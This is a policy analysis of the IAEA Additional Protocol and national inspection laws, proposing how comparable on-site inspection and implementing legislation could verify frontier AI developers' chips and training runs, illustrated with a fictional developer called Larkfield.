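Under Article 2, the state describes every building on each nuclear site, including its use, and supplies a map. It reports its uranium mines and any location with more than ten tonnes of uranium that has not reached the purity at which full safeguards begin. Iraq would have had to report its concentrate at Al Qaim under this rule. The state also sends its approved plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years.

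A state must report all fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorises or controls, even if the work involves no nuclear material and takes place abroad. For private research, it need only make every reasonable effort to report work within its borders on enrichment, reprocessing and certain wastes. Basic science is exempt in both cases.

Two annexes cover the supply chain. Annex I lists manufacturing and construction activities, such as making rotor tubes for centrifuges, and the state describes the scale of each operation. Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear materials. The state reports each export of these goods, with the quantity and the intended location abroad, within 60 days of the end of each quarter. If the agency asks, the importing state must confirm the details, so inspectors can compare two governments' accounts of one shipment.

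The Board can amend both annexes on expert advice, and its changes take effect after four months whether or not every state consents. The definition of nuclear material cannot be amended this way, so the annexes are a better model for any list of AI hardware.

Most declarations arrive slowly. The first is due 180 days after the protocol takes effect, and updates for each calendar year are due by 15 May of the next. A centrifuge workshop that opens in January 2027 might therefore not be declared until May 2028. States can report more often, and Krawec describes a voluntary scheme under which the agency receives some information quarterly or monthly.

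### Where inspectors may go, and what they may do there

Articles 4, 5 and 6 have to be read together, because the grounds for a visit and the permitted activities depend on the place.

| Place | Ground for the visit | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | Assurance that nothing is hidden | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply agreed seals | The protocol offers no substitute |
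| Mines and other places with declared nuclear material or certain waste | Assurance that nothing is hidden | Look, count and measure the material, take samples, examine its records | The protocol offers no substitute |
| Declared research and manufacturing locations off site | A question or inconsistency | Look, take samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort through other means |
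| Any other location the agency names | A question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if the samples leave the matter open | Every reasonable effort nearby or through other means |

Inspectors may also visit a decommissioned plant to confirm that nobody can use it again. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* lists this as one of three purposes of complementary access, along with assuring the absence of undeclared activity and resolving questions.

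The access to "any location" in the last row is limited. Inspectors who name a warehouse must have a question that access to it might resolve. They begin by wiping surfaces or collecting soil, and the protocol gives them no right to search the warehouse's files or interview its staff. If the state cannot open the warehouse, it may offer access to a nearby location instead, such as the street outside. A separate article covers sampling across a wide area, but the agency cannot use it until the Board has approved the technique and the procedures.

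The boundary of a nuclear site also matters, because inspectors can seek access inside it without any grounds for suspicion. The state draws that boundary when it describes the plant. It must include certain essential services, such as waste stores, but a building across the road that looks unrelated may fall outside. The protocol partly addresses this by letting the agency ask what happens in a nearby building that seems connected to the site, though again the state only has to make every reasonable effort to answer.

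Article 4 forbids the agency to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Some governments felt that inspectors had been verifying nuclear accounts routinely, without asking whether each check was useful, and did not want them to do the same at thousands of offices and workshops. Nobody defined the two words, and the records suggest that some delegations saw no difference between them. In practice the agency's staff choose where to go, and the Board can restrain them through the budget or by direct orders.

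The bar on systematic verification makes some sense, because inspectors cannot check a description of a research programme against measured quantities as they can a stock of plutonium. Checking every line would take up their time without proving much. But the bar also means that a false statement may go unexamined for years if nothing else draws attention to it.

The state gets at least 24 hours' written notice of most visits, including the reasons and the planned activities. If inspectors are already going to a site for a routine or ad hoc inspection, or to check its design, they can ask to see any other place there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours gives the state time to arrange access but rarely enough time to empty a building. Visits take place in working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and its officials may accompany the inspectors if they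 don't delay them.

When the agency has a question, it must normally give the state a chance to answer before requesting access. It can request access first if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to answer.

Military sites get no general exemption. The IAEA may visit them under both the protocol and the underlying agreement when its safeguards work requires it (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). If a state refuses access, the Director General can call for a special inspection, which may need the Board's support.

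### Managed access

Article 7 lets a state ask for restrictions on a visit, known as managed access, to protect commercial secrets, safety and security, or information useful for making weapons. The state can tell the agency in its declaration which places are likely to need managed access. Before the two sides agree on detailed arrangements, the state can still use managed access, and the agency can still exercise its rights.

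The restrictions may not prevent inspectors from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity, or to resolve the question that brought them. For example, a company can cover the control panel of a secret machine, but if inspectors came to find out whether the machine enriches uranium, the company can't cover all of it without giving them another way to tell.

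Only Brazil tried to remove the reference to undeclared material and activities from this clause. Without that reference, a state could have met its duty by letting inspectors into a room where everything was covered with sheets.

### Inspectors, their messages and their secrets

Short notice is useless if an inspector must wait a month for permission to enter the country. Paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153 requires the state's consent to each inspector. Under paragraph 85, the Director General sends the state the inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts, but failing to reply does not count as consent.

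Under Article 11, a state's silence counts as acceptance of an inspector, where previously it counted as refusal. Once the Board approves an official as an inspector, the agency notifies the state, which has three months to object. The state can still veto an inspector without giving a reason, but it has to do so openly.

Under INFCIRC/153, states are to issue visas "as quickly as possible". Article 12 sets a one-month deadline and requires multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. An inspector who holds one can travel without a new application, which would warn the state of a visit.

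Article 14 protects inspectors' communications with headquarters, including data that cameras and measuring devices send automatically. After consulting the state, the agency may use satellite links and other systems not in use in that country.

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 already requires the agency to protect commercial secrets and to share details only with the Board and the staff who need them. Article 15 of the protocol adds a system of rules for handling documents, terms of employment that protect secrets, and procedures for suspected breaches. The Board approves this system and reviews it periodically, which gives governments some control over how the agency treats their companies' information.

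Inspectors also need legal protection from the host country. Paragraph 10 of INFCIRC/153 requires immunities that let the agency and its staff do their work effectively. In general, a local court cannot try an inspector for official acts, so a government cannot use a lawsuit or an arrest to stop an unwelcome inquiry.

### The clauses adapted to AI

The difficulty in the table is that of making the AI version work, assuming that governments have agreed to try.

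| Article | What it secures | AI counterpart | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, research | Reports on work that precedes a plant | Large developers list research sites, their purpose and the computing available there | High: research crosses sites easily |
| 2 and annexes, supply chain | Reports on manufacture and trade | Makers and exporters report chips, memory, fast switches and chipmaking machines | Low to medium: few makers, many resellers |
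| 4, grounds | Visits with or without suspicion, depending on the place | Free choice of rooms at declared data centres; a stated question elsewhere | Medium: "question" needs a definition |
| 4, notice | 24 hours, or two hours on site | The same, with a duty to preserve data | Medium: works for hardware, poorly for files |
| 5, places | Access beyond declared plants | Offices, warehouses and rented computing | High: rented chips may be abroad |
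| 6, activities | A fixed list for each type of place | Counting chips, reading meters, examining run logs, testing models | High: nothing matches a surface sample |
| 7, managed access | Secrets stay covered, the question gets an answer | Covered screens, inspectors' tests run by the developer's staff | Medium |
| 11 and 12, inspectors | Acceptance by default, lasting visas | The same, with a minimum number of accepted inspectors | Medium: qualified people are scarce |
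| 14, communications | Free contact with headquarters | A slow link that cannot carry a model | Low |
| 15, confidentiality | Rules for staff and documents | The same, with limits on later jobs | Medium to high: developers pay well |

Copying the research clause would put most advanced AI work under the weaker of its two duties, because private companies do that work. An AI agreement should impose the stronger duty on every developer above a certain size, whoever funds it, and keep the exemption for basic science. The declaration could stay general. Inspectors need to know that a team of 50 in a particular building works on training methods and can use 2,000 chips, but not what the methods are.

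The supply-chain clauses are easier to copy. If an exporter reports sending 5,000 chips to a country and the importing government confirms only 4,400, inspectors have a reason to ask about the other 600. The list of reportable chips would need frequent revision because chips change so quickly, and the Protocol's four-month procedure for amending its annexes would suit that.

Article 14 conflicts with good security at an AI developer, because a thief could use an unrestricted satellite link out of a data centre to steal model weights. Limiting the link's speed would solve most of this problem. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, come to 8 trillion bits. A link of 10,000 bits per second would take about 25 years to send them, but it could still carry about 100 megabytes of readings and reports a day.

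Confidentiality would be harder to guarantee than in the nuclear system. An evaluator who had seen how three leading developers train their models would be very valuable to a fourth. The employment terms under Article 15 suggest a paid period, perhaps two years, in which a departing inspector may not work for any developer. Training methods age quickly, so the inspector's knowledge would lose much of its value in that time. Developers would also worry that immunity might prevent them from suing an inspector who leaked their secrets. The inspecting body should promise to waive immunity in such cases and carry insurance against the loss.

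The United States and China would probably reject each other's nationals, which would shrink an already small pool of experts. A state could keep its veto over individual inspectors if it had to have at least, say, thirty accepted at all times.

### What could replace environmental sampling

Environmental sampling suits inspectors because particles of uranium and plutonium cling to surfaces and survive cleaning. By analysing a wipe from a wall, inspectors can find evidence against a government's account of what happened there years earlier, while learning little about the design of the machines. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace on the chips, and the developer controls the logs.

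Records held by outsiders are probably the nearest substitute. Electricity suppliers know how much power a building used last year, network carriers know roughly how much data went in and out, and equipment makers may have repair records. A developer can delete its own files in minutes but cannot easily alter the records of unrelated companies. These records show that somebody used a lot of hardware, but not what they used it for, so they could expose a hidden data centre more reliably than a hidden training run at a declared one.

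Inspectors could also run a program that checks randomly chosen files in a developer's storage for model weights and reports only whether it found any. Like a wipe test, this would reveal little else, but encryption could defeat it. Third, inspectors could test released models for signs that the developer built them from a model it never declared. Such signs might justify questioning the developer, but they would be weak evidence for an accusation.

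Inspectors also need to find places worth asking about. Krawec describes the IAEA's Open Source Information System, a database that automatically collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, adding new material twice a day. Software tags each item by country and plant and estimates its relevance, then that country's analyst confirms or discards it. Krawec considers an AI version the most practical of the three tools she discusses at length, because researchers could build one from public information without permission from any government or developer.

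### A 24-hour request to Larkfield

Suppose such a database shows that Larkfield, the fictional developer with a declared data centre and research office, is advertising for engineers in a city where it has declared nothing. Property records show that the company has leased two floors there, and an exporter has reported selling it 600 H100 chips that do not appear in Larkfield's inventory.

At the speed assumed earlier, 600 chips would take about 16 months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the chips alone are a modest concern. Inspectors would worry more that engineers in the new office were directing a large run on rented chips elsewhere.

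The inspecting body would normally ask Larkfield's government for an explanation first. Here it has a good argument for requesting access immediately, since a warning would give the company time to delete files. At nine on Tuesday morning, it sends written notice of a visit 24 hours later. The notice cites the missing chips and the undeclared office as the reasons, and lists what the inspectors want to do: count AI hardware, check the power supply and examine records of outside computing.

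Copying Article 6 literally would cause problems for AI inspections. At an undeclared location, nuclear inspectors must first take environmental samples and may look around only if the results don't resolve their question. AI inspectors have no equivalent samples to take, so they should be allowed to look around as soon as they arrive.

Larkfield could use the 24 hours to move the chips. At eight to a server, the 600 chips would fill 75 machines weighing almost ten tonnes, which a few lorries could take away overnight. But running them takes about 840 kilowatts, far more than two ordinary office floors use, and the cables and cooling equipment would be difficult to remove by morning. The electricity supplier would also still have its records. For files, the inspectors depend instead on the duty to preserve data.

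On Wednesday the company may cover its whiteboards, turn off screens that show source code, and hide customers' names and personnel files. It may keep inspectors off other tenants' floors. If a room contains a partner's prototype, the company may cover it with a sheet and admit only one inspector.

The inspectors must still be able to establish whether the 600 chips are there, whether anyone in the office can start a large training run, and on whose machines. For the chips, they can read serial numbers while the rest of each server stays covered. A low meter reading for a locked room would show that 600 chips aren't running there, but they could still be stored inside, so somebody has to look. For the training runs, Larkfield would have to list the computing services the office can use and the hours it has bought, and the inspectors could compare the list with the providers' bills. Descriptions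 of individual experiments could stay blacked out as long as the totals were visible.

This last step is the weakest, because an engineer with a laptop can control machines abroad through an account that is not on the list. The inspectors could rule out a hidden data centre in the building with some confidence, but could say much less about what the building's occupants do elsewhere.

The government might reply instead that its constitution forbids entry without a warrant and that it could not get one by Wednesday. Under the nuclear formula, it would then have to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means. It might let them read the electricity meter in the basement, question the landlord and see delivery records. If those showed an ordinary office load, and the chips turned up unopened in a customs warehouse, the inspectors could settle the question about the hardware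 without going upstairs. They would still need the providers' bills to answer their other questions.

The IAEA has 60 days after an inspection to tell the state what its inspectors did, and must report the results within 30 days of establishing them. Like the other nuclear reporting deadlines, these would be too long for AI, and an agreement would need to shorten them to a few days.

### Who has accepted the protocol

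The NPT does not require its members to conclude an Additional Protocol. In September 2002 the IAEA counted 27 states that had one in force or were applying it provisionally. Kerr and Nikitin report that 129 were in force in October 2017. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* lists 144 states, plus Euratom, with one in force by the end of 2025. Another 12 had signed one but not brought it into force, among them Iran, Belarus, Algeria and Malaysia.

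Years can pass between a state signing the protocol and bringing it into force. Australia took less than three months in 1997, but the United States signed in June 1998 and brought its protocol into force in January 2009. Iran signed in December 2003 and has applied the protocol for some periods but has never brought it into force.

Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed an Additional Protocol by the end of 2025. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had all argued in the 1990s for narrower access, and the committee granted part of what they wanted, but they still did not sign. The concessions may have helped persuade Japan, Belgium and Cuba, which had made similar arguments, to accept protocols later.

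For a state without an additional protocol, the IAEA's assurance mostly covers the nuclear material the state has declared. Under a protocol, the agency also tries to establish that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Reaching this broader conclusion takes time even when the state cooperates, and for 2001 the agency could do so for only nine states.

An optional AI protocol would probably attract cooperative governments first, and the developers that inspectors most wanted to ask about might be in countries that had not joined. The IAEA had little choice but to make its protocol optional in 1997, because it already had agreements with many states and could not rewrite them without those states' consent. Governments drafting an AI treaty have no older agreements to work around, so they could put access to undeclared sites in the main text, though some states would then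 refuse the whole treaty.

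## National laws that oblige private operators to admit inspectors

A safeguards agreement binds the state that signs it, not the companies that run the plants. A company can lawfully refuse to admit inspectors unless its own country's law requires it to, so each state has to impose the necessary duties on plant operators through national law.

The first of these duties, set out in paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153, is for the state to keep its own system of accounting for and controlling safeguarded nuclear material. According to the IAEA, a national organisation in each country was meant to lay the foundations for international safeguards. A government can't keep such accounts unless it can make companies weigh their uranium, keep records and report losses, so it needs legal power over them before the first inspector arrives.

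### The American nuclear licence

In the United States, a private company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor or a fuel plant, and the government uses that licence to give the IAEA access. The rules are in Part 75 of the NRC's regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Safeguards on Nuclear Material* (1980), which the commission issued about four months before the US safeguards agreement took effect.

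When the IAEA selects a plant, the NRC tells the company in writing and asks for design information. The company may help develop the facility attachment and comment on it before the government agrees to it. The NRC then implements the attachment by amending the company's licence. If the company objects, the NRC can impose the amendment by order, and the company would risk its licence by defying that order.

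On the day of a visit, the company deals mainly with its own regulator, the NRC, which gives it written notice, confirms the inspectors' credentials and sends an employee to accompany them throughout. The company must not admit anyone whose credentials the NRC has not confirmed, and must telephone the NRC within one hour about anyone who claims to come from the IAEA.

The host government also controls much of what the inspectors see. A company can ask the NRC not to send a sensitive document to the IAEA. If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where inspectors can read the document. It can also withhold information completely where the safeguards agreement allows. Inspectors visiting under the Additional Protocol may take environmental samples only with the US government's authorisation.

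Developers do not need a licence to train an AI model, so no regulator could impose inspections as a licence condition. The United States had the same problem with some of its nuclear suppliers.

### Companies without a licence

Many of the companies the Additional Protocol covers, such as makers of centrifuge parts, have no NRC licence. Hirsch explains that the protocol could not take effect in American law without a statute, and that the government needed one most for places it neither owned nor closely regulated. The Fourth Amendment protects such businesses from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant when an employer refuses them entry. But they can get one without evidence of a violation if they chose the workplace under a neutral general plan.

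Congress used the same standard in the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006, now chapter 88 of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title. Under the act, the IAEA cannot visit any place in the country without the US government's authorisation. The government must give the owner or occupant written notice of each visit, stating its purpose, the reason for choosing that place, the planned activities, the timing, and the inspectors' names and titles.

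The government then normally asks for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government can apply to a federal judge for an administrative search warrant, usually without the owner taking part. The judge must issue it promptly if the government's sworn statement meets the act's requirements. In the statement, the government must list what the inspectors will search or seize and show that they will stay within the protocol. It must also justify its choice of place, either with specific evidence that a report about the place is wrong or incomplete, or by showing that it chose the place under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

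Refusing consent is therefore lawful, but wilfully obstructing a visit after a judge has approved it is an offence. For visits to buildings on a nuclear site at two hours' notice or less, the act lets the government enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the Fourth Amendment allows.

Hirsch, writing about an earlier draft of the act, thought a warrant might be difficult to get within the protocol's 24 hours but might never be needed. By then, American companies had received hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and only one had refused consent. AI developers might refuse more often because they have more to lose from a leak, but the chemical industry's record suggests that most companies cooperate once they know a judge can overrule them.

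The act denies inspectors access to financial, sales, pricing, personnel, patent and research data unless the protocol requires it. When the IAEA visits a private site, the U.S. Code also bars staff of the federal environmental, workplace-safety and mine-safety agencies from taking part, so a company can admit nuclear inspectors without worrying that one of their American escorts will fine it for an unrelated safety violation. The public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain what the government learns.

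The exclusion for research data would hinder inspectors under an AI law, because they would need training logs and test results, which are both research data. The bar on other agencies is worth copying and extending, because developers would be more willing to open their records if copyright and competition officials could not join the inspection.

A company that obstructs a visit faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* subchapter also provides for up to five years in prison and lets the government ask a court to order compliance. The fine alone would hardly deter Larkfield, the fictional developer with 20,000 H100 chips, though its executives would probably worry more about prison. If an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, those chips do $960,000 worth of computing a day, so the maximum daily fine equals about 38 minutes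 of computing.

### Why it took the United States a decade

The United States had pressed harder than any other country for a strong protocol, but it was the last of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring one into force, according to the IAEA's *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*. By then, 88 other states had done so. The Senate's approval date in the table comes from AFP's *US signs protocol boosting nuclear monitoring* (2008).

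| Step | Date | Years since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 12 June 1998 | – |
| President sends the protocol to the Senate | 9 May 2002 | 3.9 |
| Senate approves ratification | 31 March 2004 | 1.9 |
| Implementing act becomes law | 18 December 2006 | 2.7 |
| President orders departments to write the rules | 4 February 2008 | 1.1 |
| Entry into force | 6 January 2009 | 0.9 |

The Senate's treaty vote accounts for less than two of these ten and a half years, and arguments inside the government took up much of the rest. The Arms Control Association's *Lugar Says Some Administration Officials Undermining Bush's Efforts on Additional Protocol* reports that the Defense Department's concerns held up the draft legislation. In February 2004 Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, complained that some officials were still trying to stall. The first bill lapsed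 when that Congress ended in December.

The argument continued after the act passed. A former State Department official, quoted in Arms Control Today's *Bush Issues Directive on Additional Protocol*, recalled that the terms "grew more and more restrictive" as departments drafted the rules. The official blamed mainly the Defense Department and the National Security Council. The Defense Department feared that inspectors would learn secrets at sites shared by military and civilian facilities. The Commerce Department did not want to pay for security assessments when the protocol might never take effect.

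Industry was a smaller obstacle. Hirsch reports that a Commerce Department notice about the protocol's requirements drew only two comments. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, expected no significant burden, and a uranium enrichment company thought it too early to judge the risk to its secrets.

The United States waited to ratify the Additional Protocol until its implementing law was ready. It therefore never broke the protocol, but the IAEA had no rights under it in the United States for more than ten years. An AI treaty could face the same delay, particularly because leading developers do work for the Defense Department. A government could prepare earlier by drafting its implementing act during the treaty negotiations and doing security assessments at its main developers before it signs.

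### Britain and Euratom

Britain passed a new act each time its safeguards arrangements changed. The Nuclear Safeguards and Electricity (Finance) Act 1978 supported its first agreement with the IAEA. The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 gives effect to its Additional Protocol and makes it an offence to obstruct the agency's inspectors. Euratom kept Britain's nuclear accounts until Britain left it. The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 let ministers set up a replacement system, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation has run since the end of 2020.

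Parliament could use the 2000 act as a model for an AI law. The law could name an international inspection body and give its staff the right to enter, for instance, Google DeepMind's offices in London. Parliament could do this even if the United States refused to join, though few governments would want to be the first to expose their own companies to inspection.

Euratom's safeguards rules bind companies directly, so no national parliament has to pass an implementing act. The 2005 regulation applied to any person or business setting up or running a nuclear installation (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2005/302*). The European Commission proposed a replacement in December 2023, and it was in force by 6 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

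Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty gives the Commission's inspectors access at all times to all places, data and people dealing with safeguarded material. If someone refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In urgent cases the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

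Under Article 83, the Commission can also punish a company directly, with penalties ranging from a warning to the loss of its nuclear material. In 1990 it placed ANF, a German fuel maker, under outside administration for four months after the company shipped enriched uranium to the United States without declaring it. Euratom's members could give the Commission these powers because they had already agreed to share a court and a lawmaking system, both of which an AI treaty between the United States and China would lack.

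### What AI law allows in late 2026

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority more access to models than any of the American laws and promises discussed here. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

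These powers also apply to developers based outside the EU if they put a model on the EU market. Most such developers must appoint a representative in the EU, who can receive the Commission's demands. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's powers cover only models on the EU market. A model that only American partners can use, like Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, would probably fall outside them, and so would one that a developer used only internally in California. Articles 91 and 92 also give officials no right to enter offices or count chips. The Commission can inspect business premises in the EU in competition cases, so European lawmakers had a precedent for site visits.

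The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. The act requires them to have expertise and to be independent of AI developers, and these criteria don't include nationality. A British evaluator could perhaps be appointed, but would be working for the Commission under its confidentiality rules and could not simply report the results to the British government.

American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law gives inspectors a right to enter a developer's premises.

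In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law that would build on these two and on Illinois's SB 315, and would override state laws on the same risks. Khan (2026) examines the proposal clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year, but Khan objects that the auditor would only test whether a developer had followed its own framework. The developer would still decide what to leave out of its public reports, so Khan suggests that it also give a regulator a complete, confidential copy. That would be a good rule for an inspection act too.

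OpenAI's proposal would also require pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute). The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if testing overran a deadline. Khan points out that there are only about five leading developers, so government assessments might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A public body would also be better placed to escort international inspectors, as the NRC does.

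State laws are also limited because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties. California, for example, could not agree with Britain or an international body to admit their inspectors. A state could at most let developers use a foreign company as their auditor.

Developers have voluntarily made broader promises. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company, but it is not legally enforceable.

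An embedded evaluator could learn much more than someone testing a model from London. But a company that has only pledged to admit one can still decide which meetings and logs the evaluator sees, and can end the arrangement. Under NRC rules, the operator of a nuclear power station must give the commission's resident inspectors free office space and immediate access, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Congress could give embedded AI evaluators the same rights.

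| Instrument | Who may enter | What they may see | Could it name a foreign or international inspector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear statute | IAEA inspectors with American escorts | What the Additional Protocol allows | Yes, it already does |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–92 | Nobody; access is remote | Documents, the model and its source code | Perhaps, as an expert working for the Commission |
| California and New York laws | Nobody | Published frameworks and incident reports | No |
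| Audits in OpenAI's proposal | An auditor the developer hires | Evidence that it follows its own framework | Only as a hired auditor |
| White House accord | An outside auditor | What the company agrees to show | Only if the company agrees |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Evaluators the company accepts | What the company agrees to show | Only if the company agrees |

### What an AI implementing act would need

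A state that joined an AI inspection treaty would need an act covering at least the following points.

| Subject | Possible term | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| National accounts | Large developers report chips and training runs to a public authority | INFCIRC/153, paragraph 7 |
| Inspectors | The act names the international body; the authority confirms and escorts its staff | NRC rules |
| Entry | Written notice, then consent or a warrant within 24 hours | US nuclear statute |
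| Scope | Research data included; officials from unrelated agencies excluded | Partly the US nuclear statute |
| Data | Deleting relevant files after notice is an offence | None in the US nuclear statute |
| Trade secrets | No public disclosure; prison for leaks | US chemical weapons statute |
| Export controls | Advance clearance for confirmed inspectors | Exception for the IAEA and Euratom |
| Compensation | The company can claim from its own government | US chemical weapons statute |
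| Penalties | Fines based on turnover | EU AI Act |

Export controls could stop an inspection even after the company has agreed to it. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. A British inspector might need an export licence to read Anthropic's source code in San Francisco, and the government could delay that licence for months without formally refusing the inspection. The rules already make an exception for many items sent to the IAEA and Euratom for safeguards use. An AI act should give each inspector similar clearance when the host government accepts them, limited to what the treaty allows them to see.

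Developers would also want to know who pays if an inspector leaks a training method. The American statute on chemical weapons inspections is a useful model. Its confidentiality section sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for unlawful disclosure and also applies to the international inspectorate's staff. Inspectors' immunity could block a prosecution, but the statute also lets a company sue the United States for harm that an inspection causes. An AI developer's claim could run to billions of dollars, so an AI inspection law would probably need to cap claims. A government facing such claims would have good reason to supervise visits closely.

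The warrant procedure has to be fast enough to meet the treaty's deadlines. For the visit to Larkfield's undeclared office on 24 hours' notice, officials acting under a law like the American one could ask for the company's consent on the morning the notice arrived and go to a judge that afternoon if it refused. An exporter's record of 600 chips that are missing from Larkfield's inventory would give the judge specific evidence that Larkfield's declaration was incomplete. The visit would start on time only if a judge were available that day, so the act should provide for an on-call judge who already has clearance to read the evidence.

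The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles visits to companies outside the NRC's control, accepts consent from a location's owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge. When an AI developer rents computing, the data centre's owner could let inspectors count the chips while the developer refused to open its files, a problem that rarely arises under nuclear law. An AI act should treat access to the chips and access to the files as separate permissions. Inspectors could then start on the hardware straight away while the government sought a warrant for the files, which the developer would already have a duty to preserve.

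## From an inspector's finding to the Security Council, 1991–2026

No court can send IAEA inspectors into a country whose government refuses them, although an American judge can order a company to admit them. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the agency's strongest step is to report it to the United Nations under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute. Since 1991 the Board of Governors has found six states in non-compliance, one of them twice.

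### The steps in Article XII.C

Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

If the state does not fully correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off aid from the agency or its members and ask for the return of supplied materials and equipment. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority if the Board recommends it. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

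Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, calls it naive to expect an inspector's alarm to set off the remaining steps automatically, as the drafters seem to have done. An inspector who finds a discrepancy first asks the plant's operator or the national authority to explain it. If they can't, the question goes up through the Department of Safeguards, whose head sends the Director General a monthly list of discrepancies, most of them minor. Staff have to judge which ones matter. In the North Korean case, the first discrepancy was 60 grams, below the usual threshold of 100 grams, and staff debated it at length before telling Director General Hans Blix.

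The Director General usually tries to settle a case with the government before going to the Board. This protects a state that made an honest mistake, and also the agency, which may itself be mistaken. Since 2003 the agency's staff have not felt obliged to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports. Findlay supports this because it leaves the political judgement to governments.

It also let Iran argue that the Board's 2006 report to the Security Council had no legal basis because the inspectors had never concluded that there was non-compliance. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* rejects this argument. Article XII.C supports that view, since the Board must act on any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", whatever word the inspectors used.

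### Acting without proof of diversion

Comprehensive safeguards agreements give the Board a second ground for reporting a state. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, it may do so when inspectors cannot confirm that all the material they should be checking has stayed out of weapons. According to Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, the drafters did not require proof of diversion because they thought inspectors would rarely be able to obtain it.

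Before the Board uses paragraph 19, it must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Carlson thinks the Board should also ask whether the evidence makes diversion more likely than not. But if a state refuses to cooperate, he thinks the Board need not reach a view on diversion, because the refusal is itself a serious breach. He counts defiance of an "essential and urgent" demand under paragraph 18 as such a refusal.

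Findlay thinks the word "may" in paragraph 19 gives the Board flexibility that the Statute's "shall" does not. Carlson argues from the negotiating history that "may" only empowers the Board to act on suspicion, and that the Board must report non-compliance once it finds it. Carlson has the better evidence, but the difference matters less than it seems. Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, points out in *IAEA Safeguards* that the Statute sets no deadline for the report. The Board can therefore accept the duty and still postpone the report indefinitely.

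No IAEA document specifies how serious a failure must be to count as non-compliance. The agency's 2001 glossary defined the term as a violation of a safeguards agreement, which would include filing a form late. Carlson would limit it to breaches that defeat the agreement's purpose, because the Security Council deals with threats to peace. He wants the agency and its members to agree on a definition. Findlay doubts that any definition would settle marginal cases.

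### The cases since 1991

In the table, votes appear in the order for, against and abstaining.

| State | Failure | Board's decision | Vote | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret enrichment and plutonium separation | Non-compliance, July 1991 | 31–1–3 | The Security Council had already ordered disarmament |
| Romania | 100 milligrams of plutonium separated in 1985 | Non-compliance, June 1992 | None | Report to the Council for information |
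| North Korea | False declaration, refused inspection | Non-compliance, April 1993 | 28–2–4 | Council resolution in May 1993; sanctions after a nuclear test in 2006 |
| Libya | Secret weapons programme | Non-compliance, March 2004 | None | Report for information; the Council praised Libya's cooperation |
| South Korea | Undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments | Serious concern, November 2004 | None | No report to the Council |
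| Egypt | Undeclared material and experiments | Concern, 2005 | None | No report to the Council |
| Iran | Years of undeclared nuclear work | Non-compliance, September 2005; report, February 2006 | 22–1–12; 27–3–5 | Council sanctions from December 2006 |
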